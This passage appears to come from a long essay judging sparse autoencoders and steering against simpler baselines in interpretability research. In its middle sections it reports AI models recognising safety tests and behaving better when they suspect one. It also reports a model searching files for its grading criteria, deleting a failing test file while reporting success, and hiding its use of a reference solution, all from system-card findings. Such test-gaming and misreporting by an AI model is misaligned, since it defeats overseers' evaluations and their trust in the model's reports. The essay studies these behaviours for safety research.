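But the oracle is also a prompt. A language model describes the difference very well when given the right 20 texts, so the SAE's contribution is to choose those texts. A simpler method might be able to choose them too, for example by sampling only social policy bills. That would be a stronger baseline than prompts with texts drawn from the whole collection.

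In a second test, on real speeches and transcripts of maths lessons, four scholars rated how helpful the hypotheses were. Those that only the adjusted method found averaged 3.10 out of 5, and those that only the standard method found averaged 2.50. There were just five of each kind.

### Rediscovering what people already know

A truly new discovery can't be checked against existing labels. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether SAEs could rediscover categories that the researchers had withheld. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the activations of DINOv3, an image model, as it processed ordinary photographs. They then took a different set of images, in which annotators had marked objects such as people and toilets, and looked for the latent that best matched each category.

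They compared the SAE with three older methods that also need no labels. K-means sorts image patches into clusters. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF) rebuilds the activations from components that it can add but not subtract.

| Method | Mean average precision | Categories recovered | Purity of the top 16 patches |
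|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| SAE | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |

Average precision is close to 1 when nearly all the patches in the category rank above the rest. The third column counts the categories for which some latent, cluster or component reached an average precision of 0.3. K-means scored highest on purity, which is calculated from only the 16 patches that match each cluster best and so doesn't account for anything the cluster misses. Newer SAE designs did better still, and the best of them recovered 57.6% of the categories.

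Each method got credit for its best match to each category, which gave the SAE an advantage that the table doesn't show. It had 16,384 latents to choose from, while PCA and SemiNMF apparently had 256 components. The number of candidates alone can't explain the SAE's lead, because k-means had 16,384 clusters and still came last on two of the three measures. Testing a dictionary of 16,384 random directions would have shown how much having more candidates helps.

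The test also used labels to find the matching latent, and a biologist looking for an unknown trait has no such labels. Beattie and colleagues tried a more realistic search on *Heliconius* butterflies, in which different species have evolved to look almost identical. For three pairs of lookalikes, they ranked latents by how well each one separated the two species:

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\,\big|\text{AUC} - 0.5\big|$$

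The score is 0 for a latent that separates the species no better than chance and 1 for one that separates them perfectly. In all three pairs, the top latent matched a trait that experts already use to tell the species apart, such as the shape of the rays on the hindwing, as did 60% to 100% of the top five. One of the images found using the latents had the wrong species label. However, this part had no baselines, and an expert among the authors judged the matches.

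A further test on fish recovered common body parts much more reliably than rare ones. Xu and colleagues had similar trouble with rare topics until they corrected for it. This is worrying for alignment because the behaviours researchers most want to find in a model, such as deception, may be rare in any sample of text.

### A hidden objective

Alignment researchers mostly want to find unknown concepts in language models, and in 2025 Marks and his colleagues built a test for this called an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then had auditors try to identify it. SAEs at first looked like the leading technique, but semantic search, which finds passages in the training data close in meaning to a query, proved a good baseline.

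This is the clearest exception to the rule that SAEs have an advantage with unknown concepts, because the auditors did not know the objective and a method that does not use the model's internals was competitive. Marks concluded almost nothing about SAEs in particular from this result, but he did conclude that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised.

To use semantic search, an auditor needs the training data, which developers seldom release, and at least a vague suspicion to turn into a query. An SAE needs neither, but it requires the model's activations and a lot of computing before an auditor can use it. In reply to Marks, one of Nanda's colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that only question the model from outside. He added that such methods often suffice today but may not for future models.

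### A cue that people can name but have no labels for

Marks's example, a profession classifier, illustrates a third use of SAEs, between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. He and his colleagues built the classifier in 2024 from biographies of nurses and professors to demonstrate a technique called SHIFT.

Before the correction, the classifier was 63% accurate on a balanced test set, where gender did not predict profession. The researchers switched off 55 latents that seemed to be about gender. After some retraining, accuracy rose to 93%, the same as for a probe trained on balanced data.

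The word-deletion result that weakened this example comes from a follow-up post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, which deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and trained an ordinary probe on the remaining text.

| Treatment | Accuracy on balanced data |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| SHIFT, 55 latents switched off | 88.5% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93% |
| Only the 10 latents next to the model's input switched off | 85.6% |
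| Only the other 45 switched off | 84% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 1 | 93.7% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 4, as in SHIFT | 86.5% |

The ten latents in the fourth row take the model's input before any layer has processed it, so they can respond only to individual tokens. Switching them off produced nearly all of SHIFT's effect. The gap between these ten and the other 45 was even clearer on the combination of gender and profession that each classifier handled worst. Accuracy there was 72.3% with the ten switched off, 58.5% with the other 45, and 76% with all 55.

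SHIFT did what its designers intended, but it may have worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words. If so, it could fail in the same cases as word deletion. Marks cares about distinguishing a model that gives the answer it believes is correct from one that gives the answer it expects a person to consider correct. Those answers will usually be identical in the training data, and there are no words to delete that would separate them. The follow-up post notes that later studies of similar methods had promising results on harder datasets, but they still separated concepts such as the sentiment of a review and the type of product. Until somebody tries SHIFT on something like sycophancy, the argument for this third use is mostly conceptual.

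### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

A latent's response to one clear concept is not enough to show that the model learned the concept and uses it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of language models of several sizes with random numbers, which erased everything the models had learned, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model then described each latent and used the description to judge which tokens had activated it.

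For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. This is probably because text already consists of many items that each appear rarely. A random network scrambles the tokens but treats the same token in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still separate them. Heap and colleagues checked this with a control that turned each token into different random noise every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

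What did separate the trained model from the random ones was how many different tokens a latent responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $t$. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activity evenly among eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained model, as it should if those layers represent more abstract ideas, and stayed lower in the random networks. A latent for the word "she" can get as high an interpretability score as a latent for a subtle idea, and SHIFT's ten most useful latents seem to have been latents for particular words.

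The finding does not hold for every network. Bricken and colleagues ran the same kind of control on their one-layer model in 2023, and the trained network scored clearly higher. Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap in small models. Other researchers, working on chess, found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. But because the scores overlap in the largest language model, a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

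### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. In the frozen-decoder version, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned when to use them. In the frozen-encoder version, it was the other way round for the most part. A third, soft-frozen version let each direction move, as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two arrows that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

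Most of the results that attracted attention came from the soft-frozen version. It scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. It scored 0.69 against their 0.72 on detecting concepts with few latents, and 0.73 against their 0.72 on editing facts, such as making a model place Paris in Japan without changing the language people speak in Paris.

However, this version can learn much more than "random" suggests. Take a random starting direction $\mathbf{r}$ and a useful direction $\mathbf{u}$ at right angles to it. The SAE is free to move the latent to

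$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and 0.6 to the useful direction. The activations in this experiment had 2,304 dimensions, where two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore point a long way towards a real concept.

Results for the stricter versions were more mixed. Training helped with editing facts and with interpretability. The SAE with fully frozen directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, while the trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 at most settings. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. But on detecting concepts with a single latent, the SAE with fully frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE at that setting. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept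 by accident.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to count how many an SAE recovered. When some directions appeared much more often than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none.

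These results are a serious problem for anyone who reads a dictionary of latents as an inventory of what a model knows. Some researchers had hoped to use such an inventory for "enumerative safety", which means listing everything the model represents and checking the list for danger. Marks accepted that these researchers should now be much less optimistic. He had always treated SAEs as a fancy form of clustering loosely tied to the model's workings, and he expects that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

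Korznikov and colleagues call their paper a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. The critique applies much less to hypothesis generation, because whether a hypothesis about headlines is true doesn't depend on where it came from. A random dictionary that suggested good hypotheses would be usable, but it would also remove the reason to train an SAE, so a discovery test should include a random dictionary as a baseline.

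### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different dictionaries if they start from different random numbers. This makes it hard to claim that a latent found in only one of the runs reflects something in the model.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, traced part of the problem to the encoder, which has to guess in one step which latents to activate. Their replacement, published in October, works out the best combination separately for each input by solving

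$$\min_{\mathbf{a}\ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\mathbf{x} - W\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{a}\|_1$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, the columns of $W$ are the dictionary's directions, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset and $\mathbf{a}$ holds the strength of each direction. This returns to the older mathematics of sparse coding, which SAEs had simplified to save computing. On real vision and language models, the dictionaries from separate runs agreed 17.6% better than the average for six SAE designs, and the strengths agreed 35.9% better.

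On artificial data, the new method recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Ordinary SAEs did well only in the easy ones. As the true dictionary grew from about 3,000 directions to 12,000, the average similarity between true and learned directions fell from 0.98 to 0.37 for the original ReLU design and to 0.18 for TopK, which had been by far the best design in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues. So synthetic tests can make the same method look very good or very bad, depending on choices that nobody knows how to match to a real model.

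In these experiments, methods that were more consistent between runs also recovered more of the truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions. That would be very useful if it held for real models, where researchers can measure consistency but not how much of the truth a method recovers. Consistency can't be the only criterion, though, because PCA gives essentially the same answer every time, yet in the image test it recovered less than a third as many categories as the SAE.

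Even a consistent, well-described latent may have different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the model's next-token predictions changed. The changes seldom pointed in one direction. Latents involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt had especially scattered effects, which makes sense because the word to copy is different each time. Latents tied to facts, such as the country a city is in, had more orderly effects, but these too usually spread over several directions.

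A description such as "helps with copying" could therefore be true but of little use for predicting what will happen if someone turns the latent up. Claims to understand a model need evidence about what a latent responds to, whether it affects the output, and how that effect varies with context. The early papers offered a good deal of the first, some of the second, and very little of the third.

### A fair baseline for discovery

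Peng and colleagues are right that a probe cannot compete with an SAE at finding unnamed concepts, but the experiments above include several other methods that can be compared with SAEs on this task. They also show that researchers can score the results against known answers by withholding known categories, building differences into a dataset, or training an objective into a model.

A fair test would give every method the same material and the same number of guesses. Without that limit, an SAE with 16,384 latents could win by submitting a guess for every latent. The competitors should include a language model prompted with sensibly chosen texts, a clustering method, and, where the training data are available, semantic search. An SAE with random directions should go through the same selection and labelling steps as the real one, to show how much of the success comes from the size of the dictionary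 or the ability of the language model that writes the descriptions. Some of the concepts to be found should be rare. Judges who don't know which method produced a guess should check it against fresh data. The comparison should include the cost of training the SAE, divided by the number of questions it will be used to answer.

A test of discovery methods needs to record which correct guesses each method makes, as well as how many, because these methods can complement each other in a way that detectors mostly don't. If prompting finds ten true things and an SAE finds six, including four that prompting missed, a researcher will want both. A requirement to beat prompting would reject the SAE, while a requirement to report the comparison, including the overlap, would show why it is worth keeping. Differences between training runs also matter less here, because a hypothesis that appears in only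 one run out of five is still a discovery if it turns out to be true.

Most of this was possible in 2023. PCA and k-means were decades old, researchers had been prompting language models to describe differences between collections of text since 2022, and Bricken and colleagues ran their own random-network control. The SAE in the image comparison was a plain ReLU model, much like those of 2023, and it recovered more than three times as many categories as any of the older methods. SAEs would therefore probably have passed a rule requiring a discovery baseline, at least if the baseline was one of those older methods and the concepts were not too rare.

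## How the methods were used after they lost to baselines

From early 2025, people choosing tools for alignment work could read public comparisons in which SAEs and steering lost to baselines. Prompting was better at steering models, and linear probes were better at detection. No rule required people to act on these results, so their later choices are useful evidence of which tools they found worth the effort for practical problems.

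### A lower priority, then a larger release

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was the most open about changing course. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should have been easier to find tasks on which they beat the baselines, though no single loss proved much because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. They thought the field's large investment had made most sense while SAEs might still transform the rest of interpretability. As that came to seem less likely, the team turned to other projects, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It left open a return to SAEs if an important, tractable question came up or someone made real progress on their main defects.

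One defect was feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. Smith and colleagues were encouraged that Matryoshka SAEs reduced the problem with a fairly small change to the training objective. By December, the team had used a version of that change in a free collection of SAEs and related tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also promises a version of each SAE fine-tuned for the chat models. Such fine-tuning had helped in the team's own probing test.

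Nine months after concluding that the field was over-invested in SAEs, the Google DeepMind team released more of them in Gemma Scope 2. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemma Scope 2* that they made the collection in response to a surge of work using SAEs to study complex behaviour in models. The release took about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters, according to a statement quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. Fundamental research on SAEs remained a low priority for the team.

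Research also continued elsewhere. Jørgensen and Hansen's better way of choosing latents and Choi and colleagues' more consistent dictionaries both date from 2026. These examples don't show whether the amount of work grew or shrank, because researchers can keep publishing for a year or two on projects they had already begun.

### A model that recognised its tests

In September 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried both SAE latents and simple steering vectors to find out how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it didn't suspect it was being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's report on its tests of the model, describes 100 invented scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence before a compliance check. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that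 the situation looked like a test.

The researchers first trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Then they compared an early snapshot with the finished model and listed the latents whose activity on the scenarios had risen most. A latent for fake or suspicious content ranked first. They had measured activity only on the prompts, so its rise could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about tests. The list still needed human judgement, since the top ten also included latents for word fragments, JavaScript code and colons in data files.

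Next the researchers suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE latents, four from the comparison and six found in other ways. The remaining four were steering vectors made from pairs of prompts, much like the love-minus-hate vector of 2023. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as an AI being tested through a simulated conversation, and the second described it as an AI having a conversation. The researchers subtracted a multiple of the resulting vector at every token while the model worked.

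Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Most of them left misbehaviour at zero or raised it to 1–5%, and the most effective raised it to 8% or 9%. Ten randomly chosen latents reduced these mentions by less and never produced a misaligned action, so an arbitrary disturbance does not seem to be enough to cause misbehaviour.

Eight or nine cases in 100 are consistent with a true rate of roughly 4% to 16%, and picking the highest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect. The effect also varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression produced at most a few misaligned actions, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. Suppression produced no misaligned actions in scenarios about financial crime.

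Google DeepMind later presented the case as one where interpretability researchers fixed a broken test, because the 0% had measured how well the model spotted tests. Anthropic concluded only that awareness of tests explained part of the improvement over earlier models. The 100 scenarios also closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training, which could also have lowered the rate of misbehavior. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4.

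### Two prompts against ten latents

An instruction would have been easier to produce than a steering vector, but it can make the model think about tests, and it doesn't remove whatever made the scenario look fake. Better scenarios are also hard to write because, as Google DeepMind points out, models can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce tests. Steering avoids both problems because it leaves the prompt unchanged.

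However, Anthropic reported no attempt to remove the model's awareness of tests by changing the prompt. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that this worked on open-weight models. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated their awareness of tests, even in capable models. Requiring a prompting baseline for Sonnet 4.5 would therefore have been reasonable and taken little work.

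According to Google DeepMind, the best of the 14 directions came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The researchers already knew which concept they wanted, so they could write two sentences that differed in little else. Subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's then removed most of what the two shared. An SAE provides only the latents it has learned, and none of the ten latents had a label that meant an AI undergoing evaluation. The nearest labels included discussions of AI safety, living in a simulation or dream, and lessons or tests from fate or God.

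The comparison wasn't carefully matched, though. Anthropic gave all the latents the same size but let the sizes of the prompt-pair vectors vary, so the winning vector may have done better partly because it was larger. In a second experiment, which used longer conversations with another model as the auditor, steering with either the latent for fake or suspicious content or the vector for fictional versus real scenarios increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. A latent could evidently work too, but getting one required training an SAE first.

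### Whether the vector added the misbehaviour

Subtracting a direction might remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested and show how it behaves without that suspicion. But if the direction also carries some of the model's ordinary restraint, subtracting it would cause misbehaviour that the model would never show in real use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both raised this possibility and thought it unlikely here. Anthropic thought so partly because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad conduct.

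In one transcript, with the testing-versus-conversation vector suppressed, the model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually accompanies such actions. Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might simply have damaged the model's reasoning. The random latents are an imperfect check on this, because they matched the size of the other latents but not that of the prompt-pair vectors.

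Later evidence is mixed. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, a harmless feature of Python code, during evaluation but not in ordinary use, so they knew how it should behave in each setting. Steering made the model act during evaluation as if it were in ordinary use. A vector that only induced misbehaviour would not explain that result, but a model trained to behave this way may be easier to steer than one that developed evaluation awareness without such training.

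However, Anthropic (2026) cites work by Aranguri and Bloom suggesting that the testing-versus-conversation vector may also make a model friendlier and more conversational, and its own experiments supported this. Its tests of Claude Mythos 5, published that June, used stricter control vectors, made from unrelated prompt pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The most effective of the three vectors for test awareness clearly increased misaligned behaviour, but the controls had effects of "comparable or smaller magnitude". The controls did not consistently reduce the model's remarks about tests, as that vector did. The steering in the June tests was gentle, which may have made real effects harder to tell from noise.

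Test awareness may take more than one form. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes a model's suspicion that its abilities are being tested from its suspicion that its safety is being tested. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its answers mentioned an ability test than when they mentioned a safety test. A vector that suppresses both suspicions could change behaviour by suppressing either one. The 8% is therefore decent evidence that Sonnet 4.5's perfect score depended partly on its suspicions, but it is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use.

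### Latents, probes and descriptions in 2026

Anthropic's later system cards make it possible to follow which tools the company kept for which jobs.

| Job | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging training transcripts | Not reported | SAE latents | Trained probes |
| Examining single transcripts | SAE latents | SAE latents and descriptions in words | Mainly descriptions in words |
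| Suppressing test awareness | Ten SAE latents, four prompt-pair vectors | Three vectors from contrasting prompts | Three vectors from contrasting prompts |

In April, Anthropic used SAE latents to look for problems in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers began with a list of concerns, such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). An automated system used contrasting examples to pick latents that matched each concern, then flagged transcripts on which a latent's highest activity was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A language model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the most worrying ones. In one transcript, a latent for strategic manipulation became active while Mythos Preview searched the computer's files for the criteria it would be graded on.

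Anyone reading that transcript could have noticed the search, so the latents mainly helped people decide what to read. Anthropic did not compare them with a language model that chooses transcripts by reading the text. The job also didn't depend much on finding unknown concepts, because the researchers had named most of the concerns beforehand. By June, Anthropic was training probes for this purpose and running them on every transcript during most of post-training. It did not report a direct comparison, but the 2025 comparisons support the change.

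Probes for known concepts can also reveal unexpected behavior. A boredom probe flagged a transcript in which the model used a reference solution from a project's history and didn't mention this in its report to the user. Rakuten uses SAE probes commercially, but Google DeepMind notes that even in that work, by Nguyen and colleagues, SAE probes lost to baselines on English-only data.

In steering experiments on Claude Mythos Preview, directions from contrasting examples also had more reliable effects than SAE latents. Anthropic wanted to know what made the model take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers tried SAE latents, emotion vectors derived from stories, and vectors for personality traits. Three groups of directions had reliable effects, all of them for emotions or personality. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions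 more common, apparently because the model deliberated less before acting.

Latents had effects that one would not predict from their labels. When the researchers strengthened a latent labelled as unsafe and risky code, the model searched less for login credentials because it refused to continue. Weakening the same latent also reduced the searching, because the model tried ordinary means instead. Someone who knew only the label would probably have expected strengthening the latent to encourage the searching.

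The SAE missed some things altogether. In one training episode, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model wrote nothing about being graded, but an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens. No SAE latent indicated awareness of grading, and Anthropic suspected that the SAE might be too small to have learned one that did.

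A similar tool, a natural language autoencoder, became the main way of examining transcripts in June. Its descriptions can contain invented details, and Anthropic found that its measurements of test awareness agreed only weakly with those from probes. But if the descriptions are broadly right, they reveal something that reading the output would miss. Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarised the June card, reports that the model showed awareness of being graded, which it almost never put into words, in about 24% of training episodes in the coding environments most open to cheating.

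Anthropic had trouble tracing changes in the behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview to particular latents, partly because the effects of latents changed during training. Searching the training data for key phrases and commands, a method that takes very little effort, sometimes led to examples that had directly reinforced the unwanted behaviour. Semantic search had also competed well with SAEs in the auditing game. The company still includes analysis of internals in its reports, and its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives the topic about five pages.

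### Whether these uses needed the burst of 2023 and 2024

Suppressing models' awareness of being tested relied on a method that Turner and colleagues had posted in August 2023. Google DeepMind says that before 2025 nobody had observed models changing their behaviour when they recognised a test, apart from making minor remarks about tests. A 2023 benchmark therefore could not have included suppressing test awareness as a task.

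The recipe would have been easy to reinvent, however. Experience in choosing layers, strengths and controls would have been harder to replace. Google DeepMind describes working with a model's internals as a skill that interpretability researchers have built up. Some of them presumably did so by working on SAEs. If so, even the projects that lost to baselines helped researchers develop a skill that benchmarks of methods don't measure.

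The SAE itself was less necessary to the Sonnet 4.5 case. It pointed the researchers towards test awareness, but so did the model's own remarks, which had become more frequent during training. Anthropic also used a method that exaggerates the difference between two models by changing the scores from which they choose the next token:

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{amplified}} = \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{new}} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{old}})$$

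With $\alpha = 0$, this is just the new model. With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified model said it was being tested more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer. The method needs neither an SAE nor access to activations. Linear probes might have worked as well. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear probes could separate test prompts from real ones in Llama 3.3 70B and correctly classified existing safety tests as tests.

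One finding did depend on the SAE. Latents for harmful AI personas and for attempts to make a model play a misaligned AI had become less active by the end of training, which Anthropic took as a hint that some of the improvement was genuine. The case for SAEs is strongest for this kind of discovery, because nobody had to think of the concepts first. Here too, though, the researchers did not try to reach the same finding with another method.

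The butterfly study by Beattie and colleagues is a similar scientific use outside language models. Experts already knew the wing traits, so the study demonstrates a tool for discovery more than a discovery. Biologists could in principle have applied sparse dictionary learning to image models without any work on alignment. But judging by the other tests in the same paper, k-means or PCA would have been a poor substitute for it.

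These later uses don't show what researchers would have built if they had spent 2023 and 2024 on something else. Trying an SAE on one more problem also took little extra work, even for someone who doubted it would win. By the time SAEs lost to baselines in 2025, Anthropic had trained them on its commercial models, Google DeepMind had released others for free, and researchers had established ways to label and search the latents.

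If SAEs had lost to baselines in October 2023, continuing with them would have required somebody to fund the large dictionaries before knowing whether they would be useful. Steering could have survived such a rejection more easily, because anyone who needed a vector in 2025 could have made one from two prompts.

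## Earlier methods that lost their first comparisons

In computer vision, neural networks lost to rival methods for much of the 2000s. The researchers who kept working on them turned out to be right, so people cite their story whenever someone proposes a strict baseline.

### Neural networks before ImageNet

In the mid-2000s, many vision researchers tested their methods on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object. With 30 training photographs of each kind, Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce reached about 65% accuracy in 2006 using hand-designed image features. A year later, Ranzato, LeCun and colleagues reported 54% for a neural network that learned its own features. By 2009 LeCun's group had passed 65%, but the best hand-designed systems were above 70%. The group also tried leaving the network's filters random and training only the final classifier, which scored almost 63%.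 Learning the features, which was the method's purpose, therefore added only two or three percentage points on this test.

ImageNet was far larger, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories for its 2012 competition. Each system had five guesses per photograph. The network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Neural networks have led the field ever since, although many current ones use a different design.

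In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus tested a network much like the 2012 winner on Caltech-101. Trained only on 30 photographs of each kind, it scored 46.5%, well below the hand-designed features of 2006. Training it on ImageNet first raised the score to 86.5%, better than any earlier published result. The 2012 design would therefore also have failed the standard test of 2006, because the test provided too few photographs for that kind of network to learn from.

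The researchers who kept working on neural networks had reasons that did not depend on Caltech-101. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues published a network that misread about 0.8% of handwritten digits, level with the best rival in their comparison, and by the end of the 1990s a system built on this work was reading over 10% of the cheques in the United States. From 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small programme under Hinton that included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. A requirement that neural networks win on at least one task would have allowed this work to continue because of the digit results, but a requirement that they win on Caltech-101 would have stopped it.

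Papers that won their comparisons were sometimes rejected too. Early in 2012, LeCun wrote to the chairs of a leading vision conference to complain that reviewers had rejected his group's paper on labelling scenes, although it beat existing methods on standard tests. Another conference published it that year.

### Machine translation with little data and with a lot

Neural machine translation trailed its rival, phrase-based translation, for a much shorter time. Phrase-based translation builds sentences from short translated phrases, using counts of how each phrase was translated in existing bilingual text. Researchers score both methods with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

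*On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (September 2014) reports that a phrase-based system beat the better of two neural systems on English-to-French translation, 33.3 to 13.9. The gap was considerably smaller on sentences where every word was in the neural system's vocabulary, and adding a neural model to the phrase-based system improved its score. That same month, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le reported 34.8 on the same test with a group of larger neural networks. If a team had dropped neural translation because of the first result, another team's work would have shown within weeks that this was a mistake.

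By 2016, neural systems were winning public competitions and Google was putting one into use. The comparison people now cite most often came later. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained both kinds of system to translate from English to Spanish on different amounts of text.

| English words in the training text | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
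| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The neural system overtook the phrase-based system at about 15 million words of training data, a real example of the crossing described earlier with two hypothetical methods. With the smallest training set, the neural system produced fluent Spanish unrelated to the English. Giving the phrase-based system much more Spanish text raised its best score to 30.4, so the neural system beat the strongest baseline by less than one point.

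Koehn and Knowles also found that the neural systems did badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. A neural system trained on medical documents scored 3.9 on legal ones, where the phrase-based system scored 10.2. Given the German for "Look around you", a neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls." Someone who needed to translate a rare language or an unusual subject in 2017 had good reason to choose the older method, even though the newer one was clearly more promising for research.

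Some of the loss on small training sets was avoidable, because Koehn and Knowles had mostly used default settings. In 2019, Sennrich and Zhang tuned a neural system for small training sets and beat the phrase-based method with far less text than people had thought necessary. Choosing better latents later helped SAE steering in much the same way.

### Two papers that reviewers turned down

Mamba is a language model design in which computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with the square of the length as in the Transformer, the standard design. The 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rejected Albert Gu and Tri Dao's paper on Mamba, partly because it was missing comparisons.

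A forum post by river, *The Rejection of The Mamba Paper at ICLR 2024*, describes the reviewers' objections. They wanted a comparison with H3, an earlier model that helped inspire Mamba, and results on Long Range Arena, a standard set of tests for long inputs. They also thought the paper relied too much on how well the model predicted text and too little on tasks such as summarising long documents. Gu and Dao ran the comparison with H3 during the review, and Mamba did better, but the conference still rejected the paper. Many researchers were baffled, and some pointed out that Mamba had already handled sequences far longer than any in Long Range Arena.

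The demand for a baseline did some good, because it gave readers a comparison they would otherwise have lacked. The harm came from rejecting the Mamba paper after it had met that demand, and it was small because another conference accepted the paper the same year and work on the method never stopped. Mamba has been influential, but it has not replaced the Transformer. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, including Gu and Dao) still calls Transformers the standard and notes that many models of Mamba's type lag behind in quality. Other researchers have built models that combine Mamba layers with a Transformer's.

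The second paper introduced word2vec, which turns words into lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. According to CSPaper's *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*, reviewers at ICLR in 2013 rated it a "strong reject", and ten years later the work received a Test of Time Award from NeurIPS, another leading conference. Google's publication page lists the paper as appearing at ICLR that year. Both accounts can be true if ICLR rejected it from the main programme but accepted it as a workshop paper, which is how researchers usually cite it.

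Word2vec is weak evidence against baselines. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) compared it with earlier neural methods and reported better accuracy with much less computing, so it would have met a requirement to beat them. Training on 1.6 billion words took less than a day. Reviewers at a second conference, NeurIPS 2013, soon took a different view. One called the follow-up paper "a good paper" and said that the faster training alone justified it.

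### Truth probes and saliency maps

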